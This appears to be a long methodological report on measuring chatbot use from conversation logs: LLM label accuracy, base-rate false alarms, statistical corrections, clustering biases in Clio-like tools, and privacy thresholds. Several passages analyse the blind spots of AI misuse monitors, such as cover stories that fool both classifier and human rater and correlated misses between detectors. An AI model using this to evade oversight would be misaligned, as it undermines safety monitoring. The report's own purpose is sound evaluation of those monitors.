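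In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the user's task in each conversation as completed, partially completed or not completed. They then labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves without seeing the model's answers, skipping some that were not in English. The two agreed on 62% of the conversations they both labelled. But one chose "completed" 54% of the time and the other 83%, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched in 49% of cases. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only about 0.25.

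Most of the disagreement came from 51 conversations that one researcher marked as not completed and the other as completed. In a typical case, the user wrote only "Hi" and the assistant asked how it could help. Both labels are defensible because the instructions did not cover conversations without a task.

The model's accuracy depends on which researcher is right. When the model chose "not completed", one researcher agreed 59% of the time and the other 13%. Somebody would have to decide how to label "Hi" before more checking could settle this difference.

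Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of conversations in the test, so an overall figure can be high even when a rare label is mostly wrong. Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels so that the rare ones were well represented. In this sample, the model agreed with one researcher on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 39% (kappa 0.12). After weighting the sample to match WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated agreement at 72% and 81%, respectively. The second researcher's agreement was now higher than the first's because the second researcher rarely disputed the common label "completed".

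Hicke and Tomlinson treated the label as a sign of how concrete a task was. On that reading, their most active Copilot users, who appeared to complete more tasks, may only have described their tasks more concretely.

Their other labels had stronger support. The prompts closely followed an earlier study in which GPT-4's labels had a kappa of 0.57 with the human consensus for user intent and 0.70 for general subject. But these labels came from GPT-4o mini, so the earlier test is only indirect evidence of their accuracy.

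### What the ChatGPT labels measure

Chatterji and colleagues could not read ChatGPT messages, so they tested their labels on 149 WildChat conversations. Human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on interaction quality. The model labeled quality by whether the user's next message sounded satisfied.

When people agree this little, comparing a model's labels with theirs can't establish that the model is accurate. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also compared these labels with the thumbs up or down that some users gave. That is better evidence because it comes from the users themselves, but users who give ratings may differ from those who don't.

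A test of 149 conversations also provides little evidence about uncommon topics. It has an average of about six conversations for each of the 24 topics. Games and role play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and if they were equally common in WildChat, the test would more likely than not contain no examples.

Even when raters all agree on a label of intent, they might be wrong. Chatterji and colleagues' prompt for the work label asks whether a message seems likely to be related to work, and gives "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one that is not. A pharmacist might ask that for a customer. The researchers acknowledge that they never observe the user's actual intention. They interpret their labels as the best guess a person would make, and report that the model's guesses correlate highly with people's. Their results were similar when the model could answer "uncertain".

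Agreement with human raters is a reasonable standard for labels that describe ordinary use, but a poor one for detecting deception, because a cover story that leads the model to the wrong label may also mislead every human rater. OpenAI tells readers of its Signals data to treat the labels as inferred categories, not as categories reported by users.

Conclusions about common behaviour can hold even when some individual labels are wrong. The ChatGPT study found that the share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the label had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, meaning that 90% of work messages were labelled as work and 90% of the others as not work. The true share would then have fallen from about 46% to 21%, so the mistakes would have made a real decline look smaller. This assumes that the model's error rates stayed the same throughout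 the year.

### Labels for distress and danger

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of labels for harmful conversations. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusional thinking. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored the messages from 0 to 10 on how well they matched each of 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The researchers applied most codes at a score of 7 or more, but required at least 9 for codes about self-harm and violence to reduce false alarms.

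For each code, they then checked 10 messages that the model had marked and 10 random ones, or 560 in total. Three team members judged each message. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, and the kappa between the model and their majority was 0.57. By these figures, the model agreed with the majority almost as well as the team members agreed with each other.

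The model did worse on the random half of the test. The majority of human coders applied the relevant code to 25 of the 280 messages, while the model applied it to 49, only 19 of them correctly. Its accuracy was 87%, lower than the 91% it would have scored by never applying any code. Estimating prevalence from its labels would have given 17.5% instead of about 9%.

These figures combine 28 codes, and the model was much better at some than others. Two researchers read every message the model had marked for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal (85%) but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent (62%). One difficulty was telling real statements from role play, and the team revised the model's instructions several times to help with this.

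Moore and colleagues used only the confirmed messages for these two codes in their analysis. Reading the marked messages removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed, so the 69 confirmed messages are a minimum. The researchers mention euphemisms for suicide as one reason the model might miss a message, and the strict threshold of 9 probably made it miss more.

### Clio's concern score

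Anthropic checked its safety classifiers against Clio's 1-to-5 concern scores, which are themselves automatic labels assigned by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tamkin and colleagues found the scores highly reliable and treated them as ground truth.

Across clusters, the average concern score and the share of flagged conversations had a correlation of 0.71, but averaging can hide disagreement about individual conversations. For example, if 100 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 were rated harmful by the score and the classifiers flagged a different 100, the averages would match even though the two systems disagreed about 200 conversations.

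The likely false alarms included CVs, Dungeons & Dragons statistics, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and programming questions related to security or networking. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs triggered the classifiers because they contain many personal details, which also appear in forbidden attempts to track or target someone.

Besides translations of sexually explicit text, the classifiers may have missed harmful fiction and role play. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role play with sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, so these figures don't directly give the miss rates. Anthropic also has other classifiers that this comparison did not include, and Claude may have refused some of the unflagged requests.

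An analyst who treats one model's concern score as the truth will blame every disagreement on the classifiers. Suppose someone gathers an ex-partner's address, employer and daily routine and asks Claude to format them as a CV. If the classifiers flag the request but the concern score is low, the analyst will record a correct flag as a false alarm. Adjusting the classifiers to ignore similar requests would make them worse.

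The method finds only disagreements, so it cannot detect cases that both systems miss. In the invented example, the covered conversations include 6,000 about fraud. Suppose the concern score and the classifiers each catch 80% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same 4%, or 240 cases. If they miss exactly the same conversations, both will miss 1,200, and the comparison will show no disagreement about fraud, just as it would if both had caught every case.

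Both systems are likely to make related mistakes, since they read the same text and a good cover story can mislead both. Averaging scores over a cluster hides further cases. A cluster of 995 conversations scored 1 and five scored 5 has an average of 1.02. For clarity, Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with scores below 1.75 out of their published chart. They also state that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Estimating how many cases escape every detector requires further assumptions or evidence from outside the logs.

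### Why rare behaviour produces many false alarms

In the invented example, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 75 about fraud, of which 67.5 are still recognisable from their summaries. A model labels each summary as fraud or not, and catches eight in nine of these, or 60. Its specificity is 99.95%, so it also labels about 50 of the 99,925 harmless conversations as fraud. The analyst therefore counts 110 cases and reports a rate of 0.11%, although the true rate in the covered conversations is 0.075%.

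| Specificity | False alarms | Measured rate | Share of fraud labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.06% | 100% |
| 99.95% | 50 | 0.11% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.16% | 38% |
| 99% | 999 | 1.06% | 6% |

The model catches the same 60 fraud cases in every row of this invented table. Lowering specificity from 99.95% to 99.9% still raises the measured rate by almost half, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. This is known as the base-rate problem.

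With a specificity of 99.95%, the model overestimates the rate of fraud by nearly 50%, yet it scores well on the usual measures of quality. It labels more than 99.9% of conversations correctly, and its kappa of about 0.65 is higher than the agreement between people in any of the tests above.

Specificity this high is possible for some explicit behaviour. Moore and colleagues' hand review found 12 false alarms for suicidal thoughts and 51 for violent ones. If users wrote about half of the messages in the dataset, specificity was about 99.99% and 99.97%, respectively. The model may do worse on fraud, because a scam letter can look much like a legitimate one.

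Confirming a specificity of 99.95% takes far more checking than any of these studies did. The random half of the delusion study had 255 harmless messages. Even if raters found no false alarms among them, they could rule out only false-alarm rates above about 1.2%. Ruling out rates above 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value would take about 190,000, nearly twice the whole sample.

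Checking only the positive labels takes much less work. In the example, a person could read the 110 conversations labelled as fraud and find the 60 real ones. A safety run allows this, but a research run is designed to avoid it. Even after this check, 15 of the 75 real cases would remain undetected among the almost 100,000 conversations with a negative label.

### Correcting the measured rate

If an analyst knows how often a label is wrong, simple algebra can remove the average effect of its mistakes. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $q$ the measured rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The measured rate combines correctly labelled cases with false alarms:

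$$q=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

In the invented example, the process finds 60 of 75 fraud cases, a sensitivity of 80%. The correction gives

$$\hat p=\frac{0.0011+0.9995-1}{0.8+0.9995-1}\approx0.00075,$$

or 0.075%, the true rate in the covered conversations. It doesn't recover the 0.1% for all ten million conversations, because it cannot account for those the company excluded. The sensitivity must also cover the summary step. An analyst who tested the label only on good summaries would use eight in nine, or 89%, and get 0.068%.

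The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the analyst assumed 99.9% when the true value was 99.95%, the corrected rate would be 0.013%, about a sixth of the true rate. Assuming 99.88% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. A mistake about sensitivity has a smaller effect: assuming 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate to 0.086%. Even when the analyst knows both error rates exactly, chance variation in the sample leaves a 95% margin of error of about ±0.026 percentage points.

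The error rates must also apply to the conversations under study. OpenAI measured agreement on WildChat, whose users and requests differ from ChatGPT's. A label might have few false alarms on WildChat but many on ChatGPT if ChatGPT users more often ask for help with genuine letters from banks.

**Prediction-powered inference.** One way to avoid borrowing error rates from another dataset is to have people label a random sample of the conversations under study. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this purpose in 2023. In its simplest form, the analyst labels all $N$ conversations with the model, then uses the $n$ that people also labelled to estimate the model's average mistake:

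$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

Here $f$ is the model's label and $y$ is the human label, each equal to 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) explains that the method relies on how the analyst chose the checked sample, not on assumptions about the model's mistakes. It therefore works even if the model is poor, but it requires the human labels to be correct. For a label like task completion, on which two careful researchers had a kappa of 0.25, the corrected result would depend on who labeled the sample.

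The gain is small for rare behaviour. Suppose people check 2,000 random conversations from the invented sample. On average, these contain one false alarm and 0.3 missed cases, too few to estimate the model's error rates well. Combining these checks with the model's 100,000 labels gives a standard error of about 0.057 percentage points, compared with 0.061 from the 2,000 human labels alone.

**Design-based supervised learning.** Egami and colleagues proposed a related method, also in 2023, in which some conversations can have a higher chance of being checked than others. The analyst must know each conversation's chance, $\pi_i$, and it must be above zero. The method replaces the model's label with

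$$\tilde y_i=f_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the conversation and 0 if not. The average of these corrected labels estimates the prevalence, and analysts can also use them in a regression, for instance to compare fraud rates between countries.

In the invented example, people could check all 110 conversations that the model labelled as fraud and 1,890 random ones from the rest. This would remove every false alarm and halve the standard error to about 0.028 percentage points for the same 2,000 checks. But about three times out of four, the 1,890 conversations would include none of the 15 fraud cases the model missed, and the estimated fraud rate would be 0.06%. If they included one, it would count as about 53 cases and raise the estimate to 0.11%.

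Both methods require people to read conversations from the dataset being studied, including many that no system has flagged. OpenAI's rule that no researcher sees users' messages protects privacy, but it therefore also prevents the most dependable corrections.

**Latent-class models.** Zhang and Martinez developed a method that can work without human labels by treating the true category as hidden and inferring it from repeated runs of the model on the same text. Suppose a model labels real fraud as "fraud" nine times in ten and harmless text as "fraud" once in ten. After ten runs on each conversation, most conversations will have about nine "fraud" labels or about one. The prevalence of fraud can be estimated from the sizes of these two groups, and the model's error rates from the average number of "fraud" labels in each group.

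Traditional models of this kind assume that mistakes in different runs are unrelated. Zhang and Martinez tested this with seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. They collected 52,500 judgments, with ten runs per answer under three sets of instructions. The runs were far from independent, because a model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same answer, $N$ runs contain as much information as

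$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On a set of answers of which about half were correct, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More runs would hardly have helped, since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

The traditional method ignores this correlation, so its 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate missed the value based on human labels in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. It also underestimated the total error rate every time, because it counted repeated errors as correct answers.

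The revised method estimates the correlation along with the prevalence and error rates. Its 95% intervals for the prevalence and the false-alarm rate contained the true value 90% of the time on the balanced set. It needs at least five runs per item, and without human labels it must assume that the model outputs "yes" more often for true cases than for false ones. It worked best where that difference was large. Where it was small, adding some human labels improved the prevalence estimate but not the classification of individual items.

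Fraud is a much harder problem than this benchmark, in which 49% of the answers in one set and 24% in the other were correct, because fraud occurs in only 0.075% of conversations. At that rate, a small group of harmless conversations that the model consistently misreads could be as large as the group of real cases. If the model labels a novel as fraud in all ten runs, the novel has the same ratings as a real fraud that the model labels correctly in all ten. The method can separate the two groups only by assuming how often such consistent mistakes occur, and it is hard to test that assumption from the ratings alone.

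## What do clusters and fixed categories hide?

A person can check a label by reading one conversation. A cluster is harder to check, because its contents depend on the other conversations in the sample and on how many clusters the analyst asked for. A fraud request could be grouped with similar requests in one run and with ordinary business letters in the next. Fixed categories are more stable, but they combine uses that their designers did not think to separate.

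### How small topics disappear

K-means, Clio's grouping method, cannot leave a conversation out. It also tends to make clusters of similar size, even when the real groups differ greatly. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains this "uniform effect" with two clusters. Minimising the total squared distance to the centres is then the same as maximising

$$N_1N_2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2,$$

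where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the cluster sizes and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their centres. For 1,000 conversations, two clusters of 500 give $N_1N_2=250{,}000$, while clusters of 990 and 10 give only 9,900. K-means will prefer the uneven division only if its centres are about five times as far apart. If ten fraud requests closely resemble 990 business letters, k-means will probably divide the letters in two and put the fraud requests with one of the halves.

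Using thousands of clusters makes this less likely, but most of the cluster centres still end up where most of the conversations are. Clio's number of clusters is secret, but in *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of Clio and chose the number so that the average cluster held about 150 conversations. At that setting, the invented sample of 100,000 conversations would have about 670 clusters, and the group of 75 fraud conversations would be only half the size of an average cluster.

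With an average of 15 conversations per cluster, a group of ten fraud requests would have a better chance of getting its own cluster. But the analyst would have nearly 6,700 clusters to look through, and a common topic with 3,000 conversations might be spread over 200 of them. The analyst has to decide whether missing small groups is worse than having more clusters to review and common topics split among them.

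The number of clusters also affects how well they score in a test. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge five texts from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. This becomes harder as clusters grow and their members become less alike, so the paper reports the scores alongside the average cluster size. A good score for small clusters is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

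Some newer systems can leave an item uncategorised. CALLIOPE, Google's alternative to Clio, has a language model propose topics from common keywords and then assign each summary to one topic or none. It then searches the unassigned summaries for further topics. *RAILS* (2026) describes a system for support tickets that can reuse a category, create one or mark a ticket as noise. These options keep odd items from being hidden in a similar group, but someone still has to examine the unassigned items. If an analyst set aside 5% of the invented sample, those 5,000 conversations could include every case of fraud.

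### Similar in subject or in purpose

K-means groups conversations by the positions an embedding model gives them. *RAILS* warns that later steps cannot correct the embedding model's errors, and that conversations in low-resource languages cluster poorly. Cohen and colleagues add that a fixed embedding model is weak on topics that emerged after its training.

Even a good embedding may capture the wrong kind of similarity. *Hodoscope* (2026), which describes a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents, warns that raw records of actions can cluster by software project instead of by what the agents were trying to do. The tool therefore summarises the purpose of each action before clustering. Clio's clusters also depend on which question the summaries answer, and Tamkin and colleagues mention topic and prompting style as two possibilities.

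A fraudulent letter about a blocked bank account has the same subject as a genuine one, so topic summaries will tend to group them together. Summaries of prompting style might show that many accounts were using the same template. One network found with Clio used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role play, although Tamkin and colleagues do not say which kind of summary revealed it.

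Cohen and colleagues argue for avoiding embeddings altogether. In their tests, a judge matched texts to CALLIOPE's topic descriptions much more reliably than to Urania's. However, Urania is a differentially private system, so this is weaker evidence against Clio. The test data were also short texts such as banking queries, film reviews and news articles, not conversations with an assistant. Running CALLIOPE on the largest dataset cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

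### Why a cluster's size is not a prevalence

Several clusters can describe the same behaviour. In their comparison of languages, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that other clusters on the same subject might have a different mix of languages. Even if one cluster about elder care contains unusually many Japanese conversations, Japanese speakers may not discuss elder care more often overall.

Clustering also counts each conversation only once, even if it has several uses. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) allows a conversation to have several labels. In one set of conversations, 77.4% involved generating content and 35.0% involved analysing information, and the shares for eight such functions added up to about 216%. With one cluster per conversation, the shares would add up to 100%, and many of these uses would go uncounted.

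In the invented example, the model correctly detected 60 of the 75 fraud conversations in the sample. It also raised 50 false alarms, which this calculation leaves out. If k-means put the 60 cases in four clusters of their own, one of 30 conversations and three of 10, an analyst who used only the largest cluster to measure fraud would report a rate of 0.03%. That is half the detected rate of 0.06% and less than half the sample's true rate of 0.075%. The analyst could recover all 60 cases by adding up the four clusters, but only if each cluster's name made clear that it was about fraud.

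### How names add error

To name a cluster, Clio gives a model 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from nearby. If ten of a cluster's 1,000 conversations concern fraud, there is about a 60% chance that the sample from inside the cluster includes none of them. Even if it includes one or two, Clio prompts the model for a name that reflects most of the summaries, so an accurate name can omit the fraud entirely.

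The nearby summaries help the model find a distinctive name, but they can also lead it to leave out what neighbouring clusters share. Suppose half the letters in each of two neighbouring clusters are fraudulent, and one cluster concerns banks and the other delivery firms. The most distinctive names would mention banks and deliveries, not fraud.

More errors can occur when Clio arranges clusters in a hierarchy. The prompt requires the model to choose a single parent for each cluster, even if several would fit, and every conversation in the cluster moves with it. Clio placed the WildChat question about when a gaming crew should play ranked matches under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", although it had nothing to do with business. Another user wanted to add a father character to Minecraft. That conversation's smallest cluster and top-level category had the same name,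 so a reader who saw the name beside a percentage could not tell which level the percentage described.

Two of the hierarchy prompts, one for proposing broader names and one for merging duplicates, include the instruction that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". This is sensible for monitoring, because an analyst scanning a few dozen broad categories could easily overlook fraud under a name like "Assist with business correspondence". A needlessly alarming name wastes some staff time, but Anthropic does not automatically punish accounts because of a cluster.

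The preference is a drawback for measurement. Suppose a broad category combines the invented cluster of 30 fraud conversations with 170 conversations involving genuine letters from banks. If Clio named the category "Write deceptive messages from banks", a reader would count 200 fraud cases instead of 30, while a neutral name would lead the reader to count none. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how often the preference changed a name, so its effect on Clio's published categories is unknown.

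### How Clio performed in tests

Tamkin and colleagues manually reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They built 100 of the clusters from random conversations and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

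The names were accurate for 99% of the random clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. When a flagged cluster's name was wrong, it usually described the type of harm too generally. So vague names were a bigger problem than alarming ones at this level, but the prompt for naming these small clusters does not include the preference for harm. In a separate review of broader categories, 95% of names were accurate for random conversations and 99% for flagged ones.

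An average error of 3% matters little for common topics but could matter a great deal for rare ones, since ten fraud requests among 330 conversations also make up 3%. The review started from the clusters, so it could find conversations that did not belong in a cluster but not those that Clio had wrongly put elsewhere.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover known topics from their made-up conversations in 15 languages. They wrote a list of broad topics and asked a version of Claude for narrower ones. This version lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Claude then wrote conversations about the narrower topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the topics, and then assigned each cluster to the best match on the original list.

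| Test set | Conversations | Broad topics | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,476 | 20 | 94% |
| Concerning | 19,488 | 18 | 84% |

Random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues give three likely reasons for the lower score on concerning topics. Claude was evasive when it processed harmful material, this evasiveness also made the test conversations worse, and some topics overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. They do not estimate how much each reason contributed. Poor test conversations would make the 84% an underestimate of accuracy on real conversations, but evasive processing could lower accuracy there too.

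The test was easier than discovering topics from scratch because Clio received the correct list of broad topics. When it had to create its own categories, they were reasonable but less tidy. It put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". It also divided 763 conversations about academic cheating among several categories, so counting only the largest would have understated the amount of cheating. The largest category covered cheating and avoiding detection, and the next largest covered unethical or falsified research.

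Neither test measures how well Clio finds rare topics. The topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each, and even the 763 conversations about cheating made up 4% of their set. A set of this size would contain about 15 fraud conversations at the invented example's rate of 0.075%. Misplacing all 15 would have lowered Clio's overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

When topics are similar in size, errors can also cancel out, making the totals look better than the individual assignments. In the ordinary set, about 1,200 conversations went to the wrong topic, but each topic could gain roughly as many as it lost. A rare topic could wrongly gain far more conversations than it has to lose, so the base-rate problem affects clusters as well as labels.

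### What fixed categories missed in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) compared fixed categories with clusters on the same data, in a paper that shares its main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with OpenAI's study. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants downloaded their complete ChatGPT histories and were paid to upload them after a program on their own devices had removed names and contact details. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026.

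These users do not represent their countries. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All did online piecework, which probably made questions about earning money online more common. Half had no more than 60 conversations, but the average was 162, so heavy users strongly influenced the results. People who had used ChatGPT for fraud would presumably be reluctant to hand over their histories, which makes the data a poor source on misuse.

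Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, assign each conversation to one of OpenAI's 24 topics. Separately, they used k-means to form 500 small clusters in each country and merged them into 36 to 53 topics. Merging many small clusters has been described as one remedy for k-means' tendency to produce clusters of similar size. But they decided by eye where to stop merging, aiming for about 50 topics, and left 5% to 9% of conversations out of the topic results. Those conversations were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code.

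| Country | Users | Conversations | Prominent clusters (share of the country's conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | Health and wellness (8.0%), online earning (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), online earning (5.9%) |

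Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that OpenAI's categories hide these local uses. Practical Guidance, for example, covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. The criticism is fair for OpenAI's seven broad groups, but less so for the 24 topics beneath them. Those topics include translation and health and self-care, and Ma and colleagues also list relationships and personal reflection. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the 24 topics, Pakistan had the largest share of translation and Brazil the largest share of health.

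Publishing the finer topics would reveal some of what the broad groups hide. It would still not show that people in Pakistan were translating between Urdu and English, and neither religion nor online earning has its own topic. Using a different fixed question can also help. OpenAI's label only separates work from everything else, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a label from Anthropic's Economic Index that also has a coursework category. They found, without needing clustering, that coursework made up 19.6% of conversations, almost as many as work at 20.8%.

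Comparing only the largest health cluster in each country would have hidden most of the difference between India and Brazil. That cluster's share was 8.0% in India and 9.2% in Brazil. When the researchers combined the clusters whose names related to health, the shares rose to 10.1% and 17.3%.

Religion appeared as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. But one of the researchers read 400 conversations that the model had classified as self-expression, and one of the Brazilian conversations was about a verse of scripture and a religious role the user was preparing for. Conversations like this must have been in a cluster with another name or left out of the clusters, so the lack of a religion cluster for Brazil does not mean that Brazilians never asked about religion.

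To check the model's labels, one researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. The test left out ambiguous cases, which probably improved the agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a conversation was work, coursework or personal use, and 0.55 for whether the user was asking, doing or expressing. The labels were weakest for expressing. The model found 78% of the conversations that the researcher put in this category, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing matched the researcher's label.

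This casts doubt on the size of one of the main findings, that "expressing" grew to about a fifth of conversations in every country. If the error rates in the check applied to all the data, a measured share of 20% would mean a true share of about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the measured shares as upper bounds.

They checked the 24 topic labels only by comparing the overall shares with OpenAI's published figures, not by hand in this way. This is a weak test because the two groups of users differ. The evidence that OpenAI's topics hide local uses is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of those uses.

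### Finding categories first, then counting

An analyst can use clusters to discover a behaviour, define it, and then have a model check every conversation against the definition. The resulting count doesn't depend on the k-means cluster boundaries, but it still includes labelling errors.

Category definitions can become outdated. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's system for studying the steps that AI agents take. The system keeps each published set of categories unchanged and can assign new data to it, which makes periods easier to compare, though Dar warns that old categories can force "a stale lens on new data". An experimental feature lets a model answer "none of these", and a growing share of these answers could show that the categories need revision. But a rare behaviour would hardly affect that share. Sixty new fraud cases in a sample of 100,000 would raise it by at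 most 0.06 percentage points.

In the invented example, a fixed fraud label counts all 60 detected cases, whichever clusters k-means puts them in, but does not show that they include four kinds of request. The clusters show the four kinds, but privacy rules can remove clusters as small as 10 cases, so an analyst who sees only published clusters may never learn of the three groups of that size.

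## What do the privacy protections remove, and how well do they work?

Suppose the company in the invented example publishes only clusters with at least 25 conversations. It would withhold the three fraud clusters of 10 and publish the cluster of 30, so even an analyst who adds up every published fraud cluster would find only half of the 60 detected cases.

The rule has a good purpose, because a description of ten people's conversations might let a reader recognise one of them. But like every privacy protection, it also changes the data. Anyone using the results needs to know what the protections removed and whether they kept people's information private.

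### Which groups a threshold hides

If a company draws a smaller sample to save money, a fixed threshold hides more kinds of behaviour. In the sample of 100,000 conversations, each group of 10 that the threshold removes represents about 800 conversations in the full set. In a sample of 300,000, each of these groups would have about 30 conversations and would usually clear the threshold.

Groups near the threshold can appear or disappear by chance. If the largest fraud group averages 30 conversations per monthly sample, it will fall below the threshold of 25 in about one month in six. An analyst might attribute its disappearance to better enforcement when nothing had changed.

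Clio's research runs required a minimum number of accounts per cluster, which mainly hides organised misuse. With a minimum of 25, a cluster of 500 sampled conversations from a gang's ten accounts would be removed, while a cluster of 30 people who each asked once about the same trick would be kept. Published clusters therefore over-represent misuse spread thinly across many people.

Small communities, such as people with a rare disease or members of a small congregation, can disappear in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues intend this, and their definition of private information includes anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

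Anthropic now sometimes merges small clusters, which keeps their conversations in the total but can hide what they were about. The three lost fraud groups would form a visible cluster of 30 if they merged with one another, but would probably appear under a harmless-sounding name if they merged with letters about late payments. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will hide or merge more groups.

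Even so, a threshold does not always hide a small count. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### What the audit and human reviewers remove

In Clio's audit, a model scores the description of each cluster that clears the threshold from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (entirely general). Clio deletes clusters that score 1 or 2. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their protections may hide discussions of some public figures and organisations. This could matter for studying misuse, because the name of the bank that a scam imitates is often the most useful detail. Clio may delete a cluster about the scam unless its description omits the name.

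In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic's staff added a manual review for problems with quality, privacy and safety. Across the three studies, they redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, which held 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. They shared most clusters about misuse but redacted those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so the published data contain less about these methods than about what users attempted.

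A loss of 4% hardly matters when the subject is common. But in the invented example, fraud makes up only 0.075% of the covered conversations, so deleting 4% could remove every case.

The losses are also unlikely to be random. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster down to twenty people who want to end a relationship than to twenty who like swimming, so sensitive subjects are more likely to be removed.

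In a safety run, which drops both protections, Anthropic's authorised staff could see all four fraud groups, so a behaviour missing from a published study may be well known inside the company.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy adds random noise instead of deleting small groups. The noise is meant to prevent anyone from telling from the results whether a particular record was in the data.

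The first step is to decide what counts as a record. In version 1.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, it is one message. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra message. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. OpenAI set it to 2, so adding or removing one message can make any result at most about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely. The term $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability beyond that limit. OpenAI set it to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of messages users sent in the period.

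The next step is to work out how much one message can change the published counts, known as the sensitivity. OpenAI calculates 24 sets of figures, such as messages by topic or by age group. One message can affect at most 21 of them, partly because it cannot come from both India and the United States. It falls into only one cell of each set, such as a single age group, and its weight is never more than 1.5. The sensitivity is therefore

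$$\Delta=\sqrt{21\times1.5^2}\approx6.87.$$

OpenAI then adds noise to every count, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. How large $\sigma$ must be depends on one more fact. OpenAI analyses only 100,000 messages a month, so an outsider cannot even know whether a given message was in the sample. This uncertainty already protects the message, and OpenAI can add less noise. If $s$ is the sampled share, the noise only has to meet the weaker limits

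$$\varepsilon'=\ln\left(1+\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{s}\right),\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

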